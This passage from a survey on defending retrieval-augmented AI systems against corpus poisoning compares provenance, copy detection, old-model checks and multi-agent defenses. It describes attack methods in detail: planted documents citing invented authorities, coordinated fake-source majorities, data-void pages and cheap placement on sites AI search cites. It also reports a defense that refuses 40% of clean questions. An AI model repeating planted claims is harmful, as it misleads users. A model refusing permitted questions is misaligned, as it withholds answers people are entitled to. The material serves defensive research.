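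The method takes little computing time, about ten minutes for 100,000 documents and 10 milliseconds per question. Getting publishers to sign their documents is harder. The US Government Publishing Office already signs the Federal Register, but most government documents are unsigned, and Patil's experiment used simulated signatures.

### Who assigns the labels

Giving a model trust labels helps only if the model uses them. In *GraphRAG under Fire*, Liang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on graph-based RAG. Their attack plants a false relation that the answers to several questions depend on. For instance, if the graph misstates which technique the Stuxnet malware uses, the answers on how to detect it and how to stop it will both be wrong.

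As a simple defense, the researchers added a sentence to every text rating its trustworthiness as 3 out of 5 if the source was questionable and 5 out of 5 if it was clean. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts, the attack success rate fell from 89.2% to 45.7%. Letting the model use its own knowledge had reduced the rate by only 2.1 percentage points on the same dataset, although the model was not instructed to verify anything in that test.

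Liang and colleagues knew which texts were planted when they assigned the ratings, so the result measures how well a model uses correct labels. Even with correct labels, nearly half of the attacks succeeded. A working system should store the ratings outside the documents, since an attacker can write "5 out of 5" in a planted text.

TriShieldRAG, the defense with a panel of three models that all read the same documents, had a similar problem. Its second stage computes

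trust = 0.45 × source label + 0.35 × consistency + 0.20 × relevance

and drops documents that score below 0.35. The label was 1.0 for curated sources, 0.5 for unknown ones and 0.1 for the planted documents, which carried the tag "POISONED". With an ordinary label, each planted document would have gained 0.18. It would then have needed only 0.125 more from consistency and relevance, two scores that an attacker can raise by repeating the claim and matching the question. Mohanty and colleagues concede that the tag was unrealistic, because identifying the attacker's documents is the job of the defense. Even with the tag, when four of the five retrieved documents were planted, one of them ranked as the most trustworthy on 32% of Natural Questions items and 63% of HotpotQA items.

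This objection applies to the experiments more than to provenance itself. A fair test would fix the labeling rules in advance and let the attacker choose where to publish. RAGShield's test comes closer, because its labels depend on which keys the attacker holds.

### Fifteen authorities in one document

An attacker can also invent the provenance. The planted texts in *ToxicRAG* cite 15 supposed authorities by default. One states that older cast lists name Greg Wise as Mr. Willoughby in the 1995 film *Sense and Sensibility*, then claims that newly found contracts have led several film archives to credit Hugh Grant. With one such document per question, the attack succeeded 61–91% of the time, depending on the dataset and model.

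A system that counts publishers would treat all 15 authorities as one source, because they appear in one document from one publisher. In the earlier example, such a page would multiply the odds by 3 only once, however many archives it named. To count an archive separately, the system would have to find the statement on the archive's own website.

It isn't clear how much the list contributes to the attack. Asking for 25 authorities rather than 5 made little difference, and the attack may work because of the invented story about the contracts. The experiments used small models and small document collections and included no defense based on provenance.

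### Trusted sites with untrusted text

A reputable publisher's site may carry text the publisher didn't write, such as comments, guest articles or pages added by an intruder. If the system trusts the whole domain, it gives that text the same weight as the publisher's own. In TriShieldRAG, a document with a curated label scores at least 0.45 and never falls below the cutoff, so a page that an attacker gets onto an approved site always passes that stage.

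Scoring smaller units reduces the problem. Knowledge-Based Trust can score a single page, or one kind of fact on a page. But a unit needs at least five extracted facts for a useful score, and one version of the method merges smaller units into larger ones, so a new page with one false claim could inherit its site's reputation. Signatures on individual articles work better, because the publisher signs its own articles and not the comments below them. They offer no protection if an intruder steals the key or someone deceives an editor, which is also the weak point of curated reference corpora.

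### Coordinated majorities

When scores are learned from agreement, sources that agree with the majority score higher. If an attacker controls most of the sources on an obscure subject, those sources look accurate and the honest ones look wrong. Copy detection is the natural defense. To test how well it resists deliberate falsification, Dong and colleagues simulated 25 ordinary sources, five of them independent, and added attackers who all gave the same false answer to a target question.

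| Attackers' other answers | Attackers needed to falsify one fact |
|---|---|
| All copied from one leader | More than 1,000 |
| 80% copied from a leader who is right half the time | About 500 |
| 50% copied from a leader who is right half the time | 6 |
| 80% copied from a leader who is always right | 4 |

Copy detection defeats crude campaigns, but a few careful sites can evade it. They share very few false answers, and their shared false answer to the target question barely counts against them if the system treats it as true. A shared answer treated as true multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, compared with 400 for one treated as false.

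The defense was stronger against broader campaigns. In the last row, falsifying five facts instead of one took more than 700 attackers. But corpus poisoning usually aims to change one answer, which is much easier. Starting the calculation from sources that a curated corpus has confirmed would help, as Knowledge-Based Trust did with Freebase. A patient attacker can still publish accurate facts for a year before adding the false one.

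### Small and new publishers

These defenses put honest new sources at a disadvantage. Dong and colleagues could extract enough facts to score only 5.6 million of 26 million websites, about 22%. Their definition doesn't penalize a site for having few facts, but a site without a score has no record of accuracy. The weak relation between accuracy and PageRank suggests that accurate sites can also be obscure.

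RAGShield is harsher. Under its standard formula, an unsigned page with a similarity of 0.9 to the question scores 0.09 and ranks below an agency page with a similarity of 0.2, which scores 0.16. For legal and medical questions, it requires a trust score of at least 0.8, which excludes even GAO reports. Its check for supporting documents would also tend to flag the first report of anything new.

A defender can soften the formula by raising the trust score to a power below one. With a power of 0.3, the unsigned page scores 0.45 and the agency page 0.19. But this helps an attacker's unsigned page just as much, because anyone can start a website and a new honest site has no more history than a new dishonest one. Even a little trust in each unknown site adds up, since ten sites with a likelihood ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by 58.

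One compromise is to count all unknown publishers on a question as a single source until there is evidence that they are independent. Ten honest publishers then have no more influence than one, which is a loss when only they have noticed a problem. The system can recover some of that influence by treating their pages as leads and searching for the court filing, data set or official notice they rely on.

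## Combining the checks and acting on disagreement

When planted claims are rare, most flags from any single check are false. Suppose a system retrieves 10,000 claims, of which attackers planted 100 and the rest are true. A check contradicts 70% of the planted claims and 4% of the true ones. It flags 466 claims, of which only 70 (15%) are planted. A person who spent five minutes on each flagged claim would need about 39 hours.

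The defender can add a second check with the same rates. The table compares the possible rules. All these figures are illustrations.

| Rule for flagging a claim | Planted claims flagged | True claims flagged | Flags that are right | Planted claims missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One check contradicts it | 70 | 396 | 15% | 30 |
| Either of two independent checks contradicts it | 91 | 776 | 10% | 9 |
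| Both of two independent checks contradict it | 49 | 16 | 75% | 51 |
| Both of two old models contradict it, with the same false alarms | 49 | 396 | 11% | 51 |

Requiring two contradictions cuts the review to under six hours, because two checks with unrelated faults rarely contradict the same true claim. But it also lets through 51 planted claims instead of 30.

In the last row, both models flag the same real updates. The second model removes no false alarms and fails to confirm 21 correct flags, so the pair does worse than one model alone. An old model paired with an equally outdated reference corpus would have the same problem. An old model combines better with an up-to-date company register, whose false alarms come mainly from missing entries and misspelled names.

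The results also depend on how common planted claims are, which a defender rarely knows. With 10 planted claims instead of 100, a flag from one check would be right less than 2% of the time, and a flag from two independent checks would be right about 23% of the time.

### What the attacker has to reach

Flagging a claim only when both checks contradict it saves the most work, but is the easiest rule to defeat. A corrupted check doesn't contradict the planted claim, so the attacker needs to corrupt only one check to prevent a flag. If one contradiction is enough to flag the claim, the attacker has to corrupt both checks. A defender can get some of the benefit of each rule by searching further after one contradiction and rejecting the claim after a second one with a different cause.

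Agreement from a second check is valuable only if an attacker who reaches the first check doesn't automatically reach the second. In the earlier illustration, agreement from one check with an overlap of 0.3 has a likelihood ratio of 2.4. Agreement from two such checks has a ratio of 5.7 if the attacker's chances of reaching them are independent. If one campaign always reaches both or neither, as might happen with two models trained on the same crawl, the ratio is 2.1, so the second agreement adds nothing.

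The table compares the four options on these points.

| Option | What the attacker must reach | Coverage of new claims | Main source of hidden overlap | Running cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | Its training text, before collection ended | Almost none | A campaign that began earlier than it seems, or newer text added in instruction tuning | One model call per claim, plus hardware to keep the model available |
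| Another developer's current model | A second developer's training text | Good up to its cutoff, none after it | A shared web crawl, shared tuning data, or one model built from the other | One short model call, often under a cent, but the question goes to another company |
| Curated reference corpus | An editor, a committee, the sources they consult, or a page just before copying | From minutes to years behind, depending on the subject | Editors who copy from the web or from language models | Cheap lookups, expensive editing |
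| Provenance weighting | A trusted publisher's site or signing key, or several sites that look unrelated | Good for known publishers, poor for new ones | Copies of one source, or sites with one owner | Little computing, but much work to obtain signatures and trace copies |

### A decision rule

Each check can support a claim, contradict it or be inconclusive, so four checks have 81 possible combinations of results. The provenance check supports the claim if an accountable publisher unconnected with the suspect page also makes it. The check contradicts the claim if better-documented sources give a different answer, and is inconclusive if every source is unknown.

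The following rule covers all 81 combinations. It follows from the weaknesses of each option, not from an experiment.

| Pattern | Response |
|---|---|
| All four are silent | Search further; if nothing turns up, abstain |
| Nothing contradicts; the old model, the reference or provenance agrees | Answer |
| Nothing contradicts; only the other developer's model agrees | Answer with a warning |
| Only the old model contradicts; the reference or provenance agrees | Answer, and mention that the facts have changed |
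| Only the old model contradicts; neither the reference nor provenance agrees | Search for a record of the change; without one, abstain |
| One check other than the old model contradicts; the rest are silent | Search further; if nothing settles the matter, abstain |
| Two or more checks contradict; none agrees | Reject the claim, and answer from other documents or abstain |
| A check other than the old model contradicts; at least one check agrees | Answer with a warning that gives both versions, or pass the question to a person if a mistake would be costly |

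Two checks that probably share a cause of error count as one. For example, every model was trained before an event from last week, so if two models contradict a claim about it, that is a reason to search rather than to reject the claim.

The fifth row includes the most misleading pattern, in which an old model contradicts a claim and a current model agrees with it. A real change in the facts would produce this pattern, but so would a campaign that began after the old model's cutoff and reached the current model's training data. If the old model names Sam Altman as the head of OpenAI and the current one names Tim Cook, asking a third model won't settle the question, so the defender should look for the company's own announcement.

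For subjects such as drug doses, a person should also handle the cases in which the rule allows an answer with a warning.

### When every check is silent

A check that finds no evidence for or against a claim leaves the odds roughly where they were, so four such checks provide no more support than one. Checks also tend to find nothing on the same claims, because an event that is too recent for one model is often too recent for the other, and the reference may not have an entry yet. If the system treats a lack of evidence as approval, an attacker can get any claim accepted by choosing a subject that nobody has written about.

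Researchers call such a subject a data void. In *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026) created 56 of them around harmless inventions, such as a made-up reason why small aircraft at the 2026 Singapore Airshow were red. They published one page about each and asked ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro questions that used the invented terms or claims, as someone who had heard a rumor might.

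The planted page appeared in 31% of the 504 answers. The rate was 42.3% for pages on an established site or on new sites that the researchers had submitted to Google, while pages that search engines had to find unaided never appeared. Claims tied to a recent event appeared most often. Neither the choice of model nor a skeptical tone made a significant difference.

The 31% includes a few answers that only listed the page as a source, so it overstates the share that endorsed the invention. Of the 149 answers that used a page's content, only 40 expressed any doubt. The other 109, about one in five of all answers, passed on an invention without a warning. Guerra and colleagues note that defenses that compare independent sources may struggle here because few such sources exist.

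An attacker can get a page noticed with little effort by posting it in the right place. For *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*, Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) published articles about a made-up concept on sites that AI search tools often cite, and eight of ten tools cited them within a week. In a comparison on other topics, a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week, even with 40 posts. For $14, a marketing firm put 13 posts about another invented topic on five sites, and one tool cited a post within an hour. Southern (2026), in *AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds*, adds that posts on topics other than the first made-up concept mostly weren't cited.

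A defender who trusts a domain because AI search tools often cite it may be trusting a site where anyone can post. Liu and colleagues tested 22 publishing platforms and found that 15 had low or medium barriers to opening an account and posting.

An attacker gains most when the model has no knowledge of its own. *The RAG Paradox* (2025) describes an experiment in which planted pages about fictional people reduced accuracy by 95% in ChatGPT and 65% in Perplexity, while pages about rare species reduced it by 15%. Part of the difference arose because the tools retrieved the species pages much less often. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes publishing a single article on his personal website with an invented ranking of technology reporters at competitive hot dog eating, in which he placed himself first.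 Google and ChatGPT were repeating the ranking within 24 hours.

Chatbots handle false claims much better when reliable sources have covered them. In NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), six chatbots answered 30 questions based on recent falsehoods from Russia, China and Iran, and debunked the falsehoods about three quarters of the time. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) found that only 5% of 416 chatbot answers supported Russian disinformation. Links to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin sites, appeared in 34 answers, almost all to narrow questions that mainstream outlets hadn't covered. The researchers see this as evidence of information gaps, not of successful poisoning of training data.

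These studies used different claims and models than Guerra and colleagues did, so they don't measure exactly how much an attacker gains from an obscure subject. Publishing a correction doesn't immediately stop models from giving misinformation. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking organization, got misinformation from several models both before and after it wrote about the claims.

When the checks keep returning nothing, the safe response is to abstain, but chatbots now do this less often. NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025) reports that ten chatbots declined to answer 31% of its news questions in August 2024 and none a year later. Over the same period, the share of all responses, including refusals, that repeated a falsehood rose from 18% to 35%. Among the questions the chatbots did answer, the share rose from 26% to 35%, so the end of refusals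 accounts for much of the increase. These figures overstate the risk in ordinary use because one of the three styles of question was designed to get around the chatbots' safeguards (Euronews, 2025).

If the system answers with a warning, the warning should come first. In NPR's test, Meta AI repeated a false story about Ukrainian soldiers in France and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it had found no official confirmation.

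### Detecting a contradiction without acting on it

A model can notice that a document is suspect and still repeat its claims. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, call this the monitoring-control gap. They told a DeepSeek model to look for contradictions between retrieved documents, ignore suspicious claims and answer "I don't know" when in doubt. Attack success fell only from 34% to 24%, although the model's written reasoning showed that it had detected contradictions.

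The exact size of the gap is uncertain. The paper also reports that the model answered "I don't know" to 82% of the poisoned questions. Yu and colleagues counted such answers as rejections of the false claim, so the two figures can't both be right.

Their solution is to keep the documents away from the model that writes the answer. Cordon-MAS divides the work among four agents:

1. The Extractor reads the documents and reduces each relevant claim to a card with a subject, a relation and an object, such as "Coltsfoot", "supports" and "sleep".
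2. The Auditor sees only the cards. It gives each claim a risk score and rejects those that score above 0.65.
3. The Gate decides whether the remaining claims are enough to answer the question, too few, or in conflict.
4. The Synthesizer writes the answer using only the claims that the Gate has approved.

The risk score is

R = I × (1 − S),

where I measures how much the answer changes if the claim is left out, and S is the share of claims about the same subject, from other documents, that agree with it. A claim with I = 0.9 and no support scores 0.9 and fails. If half of the other claims agree with it, it scores 0.45 and passes.

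Across five benchmarks, attacks succeeded 27.5% of the time with no defense, 26.0% with TrustRAG, 14.3% with RobustRAG and 2.1% with Cordon-MAS. Cordon-MAS needs three or four model calls per question, costs 2.8 times as much as an ordinary system and takes 2.2 times as long. It also refused to answer 40% of questions when no document was poisoned. By the paper's estimate, it answered about 49% of these clean questions correctly, compared with 53% for the undefended system, so most of the refusals apparently replaced wrong answers.

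The protection may be less reliable than the average suggests. On a benchmark of scientific claims, attacks succeeded 2.0% of the time in one sample of questions and 26.5% in another. The Auditor compares the retrieved documents only with each other, so it has no defense against an attacker who wrote most of them. When several planted documents supported one another, 70.3% of the false claims passed the audit.

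Yu and colleagues also tried planted texts that present the false claim as a correction of an older view, as in Zhang and colleagues' attack. These succeeded 26% of the time on the scientific claims, even though the Auditor could now use the model's own knowledge to judge whether a claim was plausible. Pretraining poisoning would undermine that protection. Yu and colleagues recommend adding outside evidence, such as provenance or a verified knowledge base.

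The four independent checks could supply that evidence to the Auditor, and the Auditor's separation from the Synthesizer would make the checks' verdict binding. For the same reason, a program should apply the decision rule before the answering model sees anything. If the rule is only an instruction in a prompt that also contains the planted document, the model may detect the problem and still repeat the document's claim.

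### Saving the costly checks for some claims

Running every check on every claim takes a lot of computation. TriShieldRAG's panel alone took three to six model calls per question. A defender can avoid most of this by running the checks in stages. In the opening example, running the second check only on the 466 claims flagged by the first produces the same 65 flags as running it on all 10,000, while checking less than 5% as many claims. But the 30 planted claims that the first check missed never reach the second. The first check should therefore miss few planted claims, even if it raises many false alarms.

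An attacker can target whatever triggers the checks. If the system runs the resource-intensive checks only when the retrieved documents disagree, an attacker can avoid them by writing all the documents, as with TriShieldRAG's second vote. The answering model's confidence is no better as a trigger. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* reports that GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 became more confident in wrong answers as the share of misleading documents increased.

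A trigger based on the stakes is harder for an attacker to avoid if the system judges the stakes from the user's question, which the attacker doesn't write. The system should run every check on a question about a drug dose, even when all the documents agree. The attacker can still look for a question that seems harmless but leads to a serious mistake, such as which website belongs to a medicines regulator.

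A system that reserved its resource-intensive checks for medicine and law would miss risky answers to shopping questions. *AI Chatbots Won't Stop Recommending Scam Websites to People Trying to Shop* (Landymore, 2026) describes a test in which the company Podqi asked three chatbots questions such as where to buy a brand. Between 4% and 15% of the answers, depending on the chatbot, showed a risky site, and only 9% of those answers warned the shopper away. Smaller brands were the most affected.

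Checking some of the remaining claims at random makes the triggers harder to exploit. Suppose the defender randomly selects 5% of them for a resource-intensive check that contradicts 70% of planted claims. If a campaign has 20 planted claims, there is about an even chance that the check will contradict at least one, which could help the defender find the rest. A single planted claim has only a 3.5% chance of being selected and contradicted, so random checks protect against broad campaigns much better than against an attacker who wants to change one answer.
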